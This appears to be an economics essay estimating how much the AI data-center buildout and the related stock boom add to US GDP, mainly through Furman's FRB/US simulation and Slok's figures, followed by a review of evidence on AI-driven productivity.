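Furman made this point about his own 92% figure in 2025. In the Buyside Digest interview *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, he distinguished "a mechanical accounting exercise" from a counterfactual. Fortune (2025) reports his guess that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more, which in very rough terms might have made up for about half of the lost growth. On November 9, 2026, ten days before Slok's note, Furman published a simulation that estimates the size of these adjustments.

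### Multipliers and crowding out

The effect of the buildout on GDP has three parts:

effect on GDP = US production for the buildout + extra production when people spend the income from it − production it displaces

Suppose companies spend $100 on a data center, of which $75 goes to foreign suppliers and $25 pays for US production. The builders and dealers who earn the $25 spend some of it in shops and restaurants, whose staff then spend some of their wages, and this spending adds another $10 of US production. But higher interest rates and a shortage of electricians prevent $12 of other construction, so GDP rises by $23 in total.

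Economists call the lost $12 crowding out, and they call the ratio of the final effect to the initial US production a multiplier, here 0.92 (23 ÷ 25). Subtracting imports from investment gives $25, which is close to the final effect of $23 in this example only because the other two terms almost cancel. In a deep recession, with electricians out of work and the central bank holding interest rates near zero, the buildout would displace very little and the multiplier would be well above 1. At full employment, the multiplier could be close to zero.

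Furman (2026) writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that, by the Fed's own standard, the US economy was near full employment and inflation was already too high when the boom arrived. Crowding out should therefore be substantial.

There are signs that the buildout is crowding out other investment. Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research warned in August 2025 that the rush to build data centers could make it harder to build homes (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*). By September 2026, spending on data centers and information-processing hardware had overtaken investment in housing (Ma, 2026, *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*). Baker says home building shrank at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter and has now fallen in six of the last seven quarters. He thinks competition for workers and materials matters more than interest rates, and cites widespread reports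 of businesses that can't find construction workers. Chips are scarce too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that prices have climbed for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centers, which makes other products that use them more expensive.

Furman also reports that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. He adds that construction spending on nonresidential projects other than data centers and power fell 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs, with factories down 22%.

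AI is probably not the only reason other investment fell. Offices were struggling with remote work before the boom, and the wave of factory building that followed the 2022 subsidies for chipmakers had to end at some point. Baker mentions that the deportation of many workers has also contributed to the labor shortage. The drop also seems too large for AI to have caused all of it. Other investment fell by 0.7% of GDP, and much of it would have been houses and factories that Americans build. The buildout's US production is only about 0.3% of GDP on Furman's numbers. If the buildout had displaced all of that other investment, it would probably have made the economy smaller.

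### Interest rates

Companies that borrow to build data centers compete for savings with home buyers and other businesses, which pushes interest rates up. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, says long-term rates in developed economies have risen by about 1 percentage point since early 2026, partly because of government deficits and "AI-linked borrowing". He estimates that the rise will take a cumulative 0.6% off GDP if it lasts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Hatzius doesn't say how much of the rise is due to AI. If a third of it were, AI-linked borrowing would take 0.2% off GDP.

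Baker reports the common view that AI spending explains most of the rise in the ten-year Treasury rate over the past year, but he isn't sure he agrees. Investors may instead expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher. That could also be partly an effect of AI, since the Fed raises rates when demand is strong. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the same news affects expectations about both AI spending and the Fed's rate.

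According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data center investment pushes rates up, but weaker housing investment has offset this for now. If the buildout caused that weakness, many more houses would have been built without the buildout. If housing would have been weak anyway, the buildout used credit and workers that would otherwise have gone unused, and removing it would have added few houses. Falling home construction is consistent with both explanations, so economists use models to estimate how much housing would have recovered without the buildout.

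### How Furman ran the simulation

Furman used FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. One equation might relate home building to mortgage rates, and another consumer spending to income and wealth. The equations are linked, so a change in one affects the others. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommends the results to anyone who wants "a more general equilibrium view", meaning one that allows for these knock-on effects.

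The simulation compares the economy with the buildout to the same economy without it. Furman had to decide what to count as the buildout, or the "shock":

- He counts spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction.
- He includes only the part above the 2015–2022 trend. This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.
- He assumes that imports supply 75% of it: close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction.

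He also had to specify how the Fed, households and businesses respond. The Fed follows an "inertial" policy rule, the default in the public version of the model. The rule sets a target for the Fed's interest rate based on inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between actual GDP and what the economy can produce without straining. The rate then moves only part of the way to the target each quarter. If the target rose by 1 point and the Fed closed 15% of the remaining distance each quarter, the rate would be up 0.15 point after one quarter and 0.48 point after a year. Households and businesses form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't plan for AI to make them richer.

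| Case | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 point |
| Data centers and the stock market boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 point |
| Data centers alone, end of 2028, with spending steady at 1.6% of GDP above trend | +0.45% | −0.25 point |
| Data centers alone, end of 2028, with spending rising by another 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 point |

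The 1.6% in the third row is the level that Furman expects spending above trend to reach by the end of 2026.

The effect of data centers alone is small mainly because of imports. Spending on data centers is 1.3% of GDP, but imports supply about 1 point of that, which leaves 0.33% for US producers. GDP rises by 0.3%, so the multiplier on the domestic share is about 0.9, or between 0.8 and 1.1 allowing for rounding. This means that extra spending by people who earned money from the buildout roughly offset the activity the buildout displaced.

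For the import share to average 75%, construction must be roughly a sixth of the shock. Because Americans do nearly all of the construction, it would make up between half and two-thirds of the part produced in the US. A slowdown in building data centers would therefore reduce US production much more per dollar than a slowdown in filling them with servers.

### Two different 1.3s

Slok's estimate and Furman's both contain the number 1.3, but the match is a coincidence and the two figures are easy to confuse. Slok's is a contribution to growth over three quarters, in percentage points. Furman's is the amount by which data center investment exceeded its old trend in a single quarter, as a percentage of GDP. It is an input to his estimate, and reading it as a contribution to growth would confuse it with his result.

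The list of assets is different too. Software, one of the two largest parts of Slok's total, is not in Furman's shock at all.

Furman's results are also effects on the level of GDP. An effect of 0.3% means that GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was 0.3% higher than it would have been without the buildout. That difference built up over a little more than two years, adding an average of about 0.13 percentage points to growth each year. The economy has grown by roughly 2.5% a year since the end of 2024, so the data centers account for about 5% of growth, or 11% together with the stock market.

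But the effect probably didn't build up evenly, because the spending accelerated. An upper limit for Slok's period comes from assuming that all of it arrived in the first three quarters of 2026:

| What the simulation includes | Effect on the level of GDP | Largest possible share of the 2.24% growth in Slok's period |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 0.3% | 13% |
| Data centers and the stock market | 0.6% | 27% |

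This assumes that the buildout had not lowered GDP before 2026. Even at the limit, both shares are well below 65%, though software accounts for part of the gap.

### Changing the assumptions

Furman calls his exercise "just one model, not the definitive truth" and says a full answer should draw on several approaches. Readers can change the assumptions on his website. The model is close to linear, so the effects of some changes are easy to approximate by hand.

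The import share matters most within his own list. The table keeps the multiplier at 0.92.

| Import share | US production, % of GDP | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.5% |
| 75% (Furman's assumption) | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| 85% | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.1% |

Furman says the trade data suggest that the share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller. But some of the imported equipment contains chips that American companies designed, and if their profits show up in US exports, the effective share could be lower.

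The trend is also debatable. Total spending in Furman's categories is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, so he assumes that nearly half of it would have happened anyway. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) instead counts what the hyperscalers spend above their 2022 level and adds other companies' AI spending, for a total of $581 billion in the United States in 2026, or 1.8% of GDP. With that figure, the same calculation gives an effect of about 0.4%. Goldman's baseline is probably too low for this purpose, because a fixed 2022 level doesn't allow for ordinary growth. The choice of trend matters less than the gap between 1.3% and 1.8% suggests, because most of the difference is spent on imports.

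Leaving out software may be the most important choice. On Carson Group's figures, software investment grew about 5 percentage points faster in 2025 than its old trend, an excess equal to about 0.12% of GDP that year. If it kept up that pace from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026, the excess would be nearly 0.3% of GDP. Since Americans write most of the software, including it could almost double Furman's effect. Some of the excess is unrelated to AI, so the true addition is probably smaller.

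A broader comparison by Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, supports this. It includes software, research and development, and power construction, and compares spending with its 2011–2022 trend. They estimate that spending above that trend had added about half a percent to GDP by the second quarter of 2025.

The policy rule lowers Furman's estimate. If the Fed had ignored the extra demand, interest rates would have stayed lower and the buildout would have displaced less other spending. That isn't realistic with inflation above target. Goldman Sachs expects the Fed to raise rates in December 2026 and again in March 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sees Global Economic Growth Reaching 2.8% in 2027* (2026), so the Fed seems likely to act roughly as the rule prescribes.

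Furman also excludes any productivity gains from AI or the new equipment. A model of national totals can't capture a shortage of electricians in one county or of memory chips worldwide. If such shortages are severe, the buildout displaced more economic activity than the simulation allows for.

### The stock market

The second engine in Furman's title is the stock market. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. People who feel richer spend more, which economists call the wealth effect:

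extra spending = increase in wealth × spending per extra dollar of wealth

Estimates of the last term are small. The economist Jared Bernstein cites 2.8 cents for each dollar of stock market wealth in his newsletter, econjared. Bivens uses about 2 cents in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the Economic Policy Institute.

Adding the stock market raises Furman's estimate of the effect on GDP by about 0.3% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. At those rates of spending out of wealth, the increase requires $3.6 trillion to $5 trillion of extra wealth, and somewhat more if part of the spending goes on imports or the Fed offsets some of it. Stocks linked to data centers rose by $9.4 trillion in the year to June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026), though foreigners own some of them.

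Goldman similarly estimates, according to Lichtenberg, that the AI wealth effect added 0.4 percentage point to consumer spending growth over the past year, or 0.25% of GDP. Baker reaches the same conclusion from incomes. Total wages rose only 0.6% over the year after inflation, too little to support consumer spending that grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter. He thinks people are drawing on some of their savings, but that richer households' spending from stock gains matters more.

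The GDP accounts record this spending as consumption, so Slok's 1.3 points don't change when an Nvidia shareholder buys a new sofa or eats out more often. An accounting share can therefore miss part of AI's effect, even while it overstates the part that comes from imported servers.

Whether the stock boom belongs in the counterfactual depends on whether we remove only AI investment or the whole AI boom. Chipmakers' shares rose largely because data centers bought their chips, and would have risen much less without the buildout. But investors were also betting on future AI profits, and might have done so with far fewer data centers. The 0.3% is therefore the better estimate for AI investment, and the 0.6% for the whole boom.

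### A high level adds nothing to growth

Investment adds to GDP growth only while investment is rising. In the hypothetical economy below, businesses buy only domestically made AI equipment, and the rest of GDP stays at $980 billion.

| Year | AI investment ($ billion) | GDP ($ billion) | Contribution to growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 1,010 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,020 | +1.0 |
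| 4 | 40 | 1,020 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,010 | −1.0 |

In year 4, businesses spend twice as much on AI as in year 1, but AI investment adds nothing to GDP growth. In year 5, they still spend 50% more than in year 1, but AI investment subtracts from GDP growth because spending has fallen since year 4.

Forecasters usually give AI investment as a share of GDP. If that share stays at 3% while the economy grows 2% a year, investment also grows 2% and contributes 0.06 percentage points to GDP growth, which is close enough to zero for most purposes.

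Furman's scenarios show the same thing. If spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP above trend, the effect on GDP rises from 0.3% to 0.45% by the end of 2028, which adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. If spending keeps climbing, it adds about 0.18 percentage points a year.

### Forecasts of AI investment

Forecasters expect spending to keep rising, but by less each year. The table uses forecasts from August 2026. The hyperscaler figures for 2025 and from 2027 onward come from Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026). The 2026 figure is the $794 billion consensus that Goldman cites, expressed as a share of GDP.

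| Year | Hyperscaler spending worldwide, % of US GDP | Change | Goldman's US AI investment, % of GDP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | about 2.4 | +1.0 | 1.8 | – |
| 2027 | 3.1 | +0.7 | 2.5 | +0.7 |
| 2028 | about 3 | about 0 | 2.8 | +0.3 |

Slok stresses that the change in hyperscalers' spending as a share of GDP is what adds to or subtracts from GDP. On the consensus forecast, their direct boost would disappear in 2028, even though that share would be more than double its 2025 level.

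Hatzius expects the boost to start fading sooner. In the October note reported by Lichtenberg, Hatzius wrote that the growth impulse from the AI boom would peak in late 2026 or early 2027. He still expected AI investment to rise, but more slowly as a share of GDP, and the wealth effect to shrink. In its November outlook, Goldman expects the largest year-over-year change in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

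Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects annualized AI spending to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027. Goldman estimates that this increase of about half a trillion dollars would add 0.6 percentage point to GDP growth in 2027, or 0.2 point without semiconductors. Goldman says the investment statistics undercount semiconductors, so the official data could show a boost closer to 0.2 point.

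These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because analysts have predicted a plateau before. In September 2025 they expected hyperscalers to spend $465 billion in 2026 and $495 billion in 2027, as Slok and colleagues show. By October 2026 they expected $892 billion and $1,131 billion, with the leveling-off coming later. The finance economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a much longer boom, with spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). Spending started well below that average and would have to rise well above it later, so on his forecast the boost would last beyond 2027.

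### What a reversal would do

Furman also used the model to estimate what would happen if the data center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared. The model is basically symmetric, so the result is roughly the boom in reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. An economy growing at 2% would slow to about 1.5%, which is "nothing resembling a recession".

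Capital Economics also expects slower growth without a recession, provided that demand for AI services holds up. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), this is because data center projects take a long time to finish and technology companies have hired few people they would need to lay off. Equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more.

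Slok is more worried. He points out that housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% in late 2008, and blames this for the severity of the recession at the time. Data center spending is rising by about 0.85% of GDP a year, and he argues that it could fall as quickly. But housing construction is domestic work, whereas most of the equipment in a data center is imported. With Furman's 75% import share, a fall in data center spending of 0.85% of GDP would reduce US production by only about 0.2% of GDP.

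The larger danger is a fall in stock prices, and estimates of the damage vary widely.

| Scenario | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|
| The buildout ends and AI stock gains disappear (Furman) | Growth lower by 0.5 point, then by 0.25 point |
| Falling stock prices cut household wealth by $10 trillion (Bivens) | Consumer spending lower by about 0.65% of GDP |
| Stocks fall as they did in the dot-com bust, cutting household wealth by 8% (The Economist) | Consumer spending lower by 1.6% of GDP |

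The last estimate comes from *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly. The Economist thinks a drop of that size would be enough to cause a recession, and expects the effect on consumers to be much larger than the effect of lower AI investment. Its estimate is more than twice Bivens's because it assumes a different fall in wealth and uses a different rule of thumb for spending. Neither calculation allows for the Fed cutting interest rates in response, which would reduce the damage.

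A crash might also reinforce itself, which a symmetric model would miss. In a theoretical model by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, high share prices support rapid AI investment but last only while investors collectively believe in them. A loss of confidence can then cause the crash that investors feared. The model shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Furman's estimate of half a point is reasonable if investment falls in an orderly way, but probably too low if investors panic.

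The recent fall in data-center-linked stocks is a partial test of how the economy would do without the buildout. These stocks have lost $4.2 trillion since June, close to half of the previous year's gain, EconoTimes reports. If households cut spending by 2 to 2.8 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, consumer spending should eventually fall by $84 billion to $118 billion a year, or about 0.3% of GDP. Consumer spending still grew strongly in the third quarter, but households usually take longer than a few months to adjust to a change in wealth.

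## Whether the use of AI shows up in productivity

Furman's simulation covers the building and financing of AI capacity but excludes any gains from using it, and Slok's 1.3 points also exclude those gains. BEA records investment when a company buys a server or a software license, so AI investment would have contributed just as much to growth if the servers and software had never been used.

The rest of Slok's note is also about the AI buildout. He adds that his figures don't subtract imports and that the net boost is "likely somewhat smaller". "Somewhat" is mild, since imports probably offset about half of the boost. He concludes that anyone forecasting markets for 2027 is making assumptions about "the pace and magnitude of the AI data center buildout". Measuring how much more an insurer or a hospital gets done with AI requires a different kind of accounting.

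### Dividing growth by what produced it

Slok's estimate divides GDP growth by who bought the output. Growth accounting divides it by what produced the output:

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labor growth + TFP growth

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third. TFP, or total factor productivity, is the part of growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. FXStreet's *An analysis of US potential economic growth* gives efficiency and process improvements as examples. Economists calculate TFP by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from growth, so it also includes any errors in those figures.

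The table applies the equation to average growth rates for US businesses over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026, from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). It assumes that α is exactly a third.

| Source of growth | Growth | Contribution to output growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| Hours worked | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Changes in workers' skills and experience | – | about 0.1 |
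| TFP | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Output | 2.4% | 2.4 |

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew 2.0% over the same period (2.4% − 0.4%). TFP growth accounted for a little over half of that. Most of the rest came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more capital to work with.

AI can affect several of these terms:

| What happens | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Americans build a data center | Output and hours worked both rise |
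| A company installs an imported server | Capital rises, but output doesn't yet |
| The server starts serving paying customers | Output rises, and the accounts credit capital |
| An insurer's staff handle more claims per hour with AI | Labor productivity rises, and TFP rises if the gain exceeds the cost of the AI |
| A chatbot gives a household free legal advice | Nowhere |

AI investment can account for most of GDP growth even if AI adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). For example, if hours, capital and output all grow 2%, and all the extra output is data centers, AI investment accounts for 100% of growth while TFP stays the same.

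The buildout can even lower measured TFP temporarily. A server that lasts five years has to earn roughly 28% of its price each year, 20% to replace it and perhaps 8% as a return. Growth accounting assumes that it earns this much. Data center spending above trend is about 1.3% of GDP, so a year of it should raise output by nearly 0.4% (1.3% × 28%). If the machines sit in unfinished buildings, capital rises but output doesn't, and measured TFP falls by about 0.4%.

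### Slok's notes on productivity and profits

A month before the 65% note, Slok published two notes with gloomier titles. Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* uses total factor productivity (TFP). In the other, published on October 24, he found "zero financial payoff" outside tech. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) takes its headline from that finding. The seven are the "magnificent seven", the largest technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. Slok calls the rest of the index the S&P 493.

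Slok's summer notes measure the payoff by profit margins, meaning profit as a share of sales. Apollo's *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* (June 30) found no sign of margins rising outside tech. In August, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) broke margins down by industry. They had stayed near 6% for makers of consumer staples and near 8% for sellers of discretionary goods, and had halved in health care since 2015. The health care decline covers many years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect.

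Margins are also a poor measure of productivity, because competition can force firms to pass the whole gain on to customers. Suppose a firm sells $100 of services that cost it $90 to produce, and AI cuts the cost to $81. If rivals make the same saving and the price falls to $90, the firm earns $9 on $90 of sales. Its margin is still 10%, though it now produces the same services with a tenth less labor and capital.

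If that were happening widely, prices in industries that use a lot of AI should be falling relative to other prices. In August, the Minneapolis Fed described lower inflation from AI as possible but "not yet evident". That makes it less likely that productivity has risen a lot while margins have stayed flat.

Revenue per employee shows a similar pattern. Kedrosky (2026), in *Nine Charts on the AI Boom*, reports that it is climbing at the largest tech companies but has been essentially flat since 2019, after inflation, at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. He attributes the climb to layoffs as well as AI use. Revenue per employee also rises when a company outsources work or sells many more chips to other companies' data centers, so the gain at the largest tech companies isn't all from using AI.

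The October notes don't contradict the 65% estimate. Slok thinks companies are spending heavily now because investors expect AI's users to profit later. In the June note, he writes that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" that margins at the S&P 493 will eventually rise. The investment adds to GDP whether or not those margins rise, though it is unlikely to continue for long if they don't.

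### The best official evidence of gains

Labor productivity has been growing quickly. In early November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). On December 8, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. Output rose at a 4.9% rate, while hours worked didn't rise.

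A single quarter is weak evidence, though, and some of this quarter's extra productivity comes from a new estimate of software prices rather than faster work. Nearly all of the revision came from BEA's new output figures of November 25, which were higher partly because BEA had lowered that estimate.

Productivity growth is less dramatic over longer periods. BLS puts it at 2.4% over the past year, up from the 2.1% in the title of its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. That is a real improvement, but ChatGPT came out three years into the later period, and growth over the past year was barely faster than that period's average. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year.

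BLS estimates that productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the past year, compared with 2.4% for the nonfarm business sector as a whole. These corporations include the big sellers of AI, so the figure is compatible with Slok's finding about other companies. It may also be too high. Nonfinancial corporations produce roughly two-thirds of nonfarm business output, so if both figures are right, productivity in the remaining third must have fallen by nearly 3%. That is hard to believe, and the gap more likely reflects differences in how statisticians measure the two sectors.

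The effect of using AI seems more likely to show up in the information sector, which includes software publishers and data-hosting companies, because programmers were early users. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. That would fit with AI making workers more productive. But a cloud company that fills a building with servers also produces far more per employee, simply because it has more capital, and labor productivity can't separate that effect from the effect of using AI.

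### Working better or working harder

TFP removes the effect of extra capital, but it still rises when firms use the workers and machines they already have more intensively. If a factory runs its machines for longer each week, output rises and the amount of capital doesn't. The San Francisco Fed estimates this effect, called utilization, and subtracts it:

| Quarter | TFP growth (annual rate) | Utilization growth | Adjusted TFP growth |
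|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.2% | 2.3% | −2.1% |
| Q2 2026 | −0.3% | 1.9% | −2.2% |
| Average | 1.1% | 1.5% | −0.4% |

On these figures, harder use of existing workers and equipment more than explains the growth in TFP. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written for the think tank CSIS, Phil Luck gets much the same result for the four quarters ending one quarter earlier, when adjusted TFP grew 0.07%. He also finds that slower growth in labor input is enough to account for the whole measured pickup in productivity. He sees whether that lasts as the central uncertainty.

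The table uses data from August. BEA's September update added about 0.2 point to GDP growth over those four quarters, which would move the adjusted average closer to zero but probably not above it. The strong third quarter of 2026 won't change the yearly rate of unadjusted TFP growth much, because it will replace the third quarter of 2025, which was nearly as strong. BLS's figures for output and hours imply that TFP grew at an annual rate of about 4% in the third quarter of 2026.

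Annual data also show no acceleration in productivity that would suggest an effect from AI. BLS estimates that total factor productivity grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*.

Optimists can point to the 1990s, when labor productivity began outpacing TFP in mid-1996, several years before the full benefits of the internet appeared in the data. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Fed researchers see the same pattern now. The researchers take this to mean that individual employees are working faster while the workforce as a whole hasn't become more efficient. A simpler reading, based on growth accounting, is that workers have more capital, as they usually do when labor productivity outpaces TFP. Much of the new capital in 2026 is computers, and a buildout would produce this pattern whether or not it later pays off.

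### Evidence from workers and companies

Surveys of workers find much larger effects than the national data do. FS Insight's *Why I Think Revenue Per Employee Is Going to Become Wall Street’s Hottest Metric* (2025) cites research finding that generative AI saved users about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week and made them 33% more productive in each hour they used it.

If half of all workers saved 2.2 hours a week and used the time to produce more, output per hour across the economy would rise by nearly 3%. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth, enough to notice. Either fewer people save that much, or a lot of the saved time doesn't become output. People may overestimate how much time they save, spend it checking the AI's work, or go home earlier.

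*Jevons Paradox* (Slok, 2026) describes a study by the payments company Ramp that linked AI spending to workforce records at 21,559 US firms. Firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10% over the next two years. All of the growth came from the heaviest users, where entry-level jobs rose by about 12%. Headcount growth doesn't measure productivity, however. If a firm's output also grew 10%, output per worker didn't change. Growing firms may also be more likely to buy AI.

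The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, the conference calls in which they present results to investors, but that AI's effect on productivity isn't clear in aggregate data. Executives have good reason to sound enthusiastic about an expensive purchase, so I'd treat the calls as evidence of what companies are trying rather than what they have achieved.

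Furman believes AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". That seems about right. Labor productivity is growing well, and the information sector's results are consistent with an effect from AI. But adjusted TFP, the measure that comes closest to isolating better ways of working, is flat or falling.

### Why gains could be late or hidden

Companies may need to reorganize before AI helps them much. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. A February speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) draws the same parallel and cites a McKinsey finding that most businesses using AI are still experimenting or running pilots. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* suggests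 that AI is changing so fast that firms may be busy learning each new tool instead of rethinking their business.

Slok expects the delay to be longest in regulated industries such as banking and health care, where firms have to overhaul their processes and meet privacy requirements. He warns that many AI stocks face a painful fall if the gains take five years instead of five months, according to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains...*.

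Other gains may never appear in GDP, which counts services at their market price. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 visit to an accountant, the household is better off and GDP is lower. Slok pointed out in February that competition among AI developers is driving the price to users toward zero (Fortune, 2026). In a July article on the earnings-call study, Fortune (2026) suggested that the payoff might go unseen because it takes the form of cheaper and more abundant output. This is less of a problem for services that businesses buy, because a cheaper input lowers the buyer's costs, and statisticians can see the gain if they measure the seller's and the buyer's prices correctly.

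Reorganization also costs money, most of which the national accounts don't count as investment. In the invented example below, ten of an insurance office's 100 employees spend a year redesigning the work around AI.

| Year | Employees handling claims | Employees redesigning the work | Claims per week | Claims per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
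| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 12 |

Measured productivity falls 10% in the second year because the redesign, though a valuable asset, doesn't count as output. It then jumps 33%, which overstates the improvement as much as the earlier figure understated it. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart.

The J-curve could be making productivity growth look too low now, but a large understatement would require a large increase in unmeasured investment, such as retraining and redesign. This investment lowers measured growth only when it rises, just as AI investment adds to growth only when it rises. To understate growth by one percentage point, it would have to rise by 1% of GDP, or about $340 billion, every year. Software investment rose by about 0.35% of GDP in 2025, so companies would have needed to add about $3 of retraining and redesign for every extra dollar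 of software. An understatement of a few tenths of a point is much more plausible.

### Telling delay from absence

National data can rule out a large effect on productivity fairly soon, but not a small one. Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over the next decade, according to BMO Economics. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and cut that to between 1.0 and 1.2 a few months later. The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, according to Fortune's February article.

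Suppose TFP growth typically strays from its average by 1 point in any given year for reasons unrelated to AI. To distinguish an effect from that noise with reasonable confidence, economists need about

years of data = (2 ÷ effect in points)²

If AI added 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, the effect would take four years to detect, and an effect of 0.2 point would take a century. Most forecasters should therefore expect "no signs of AI in the productivity data", even if they are right that AI helps. The lack of signs does count against the idea that AI is already adding a point a year.

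Comparisons between companies can detect smaller effects, because a recession or a tariff affects both adopters and non-adopters. The most convincing test would be an experiment in which a company gives its offices an AI tool in random order and records each office's output per hour. Without an experiment, researchers can compare firms by how long they have used AI. If the gains are merely delayed, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should show an early dip in productivity and a visible burst of spending on training, and should by now be pulling ahead of firms that adopted it in 2025. If early adopters outside tech are still no more productive than other firms after five or six years, delay is no longer a good explanation for the missing gains.

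The end of the investment boom would provide another test. Utilization can't rise forever, and capital deepening slows when companies buy fewer servers. If AI has made businesses more efficient, adjusted TFP should keep growing after both sources of growth have faded.
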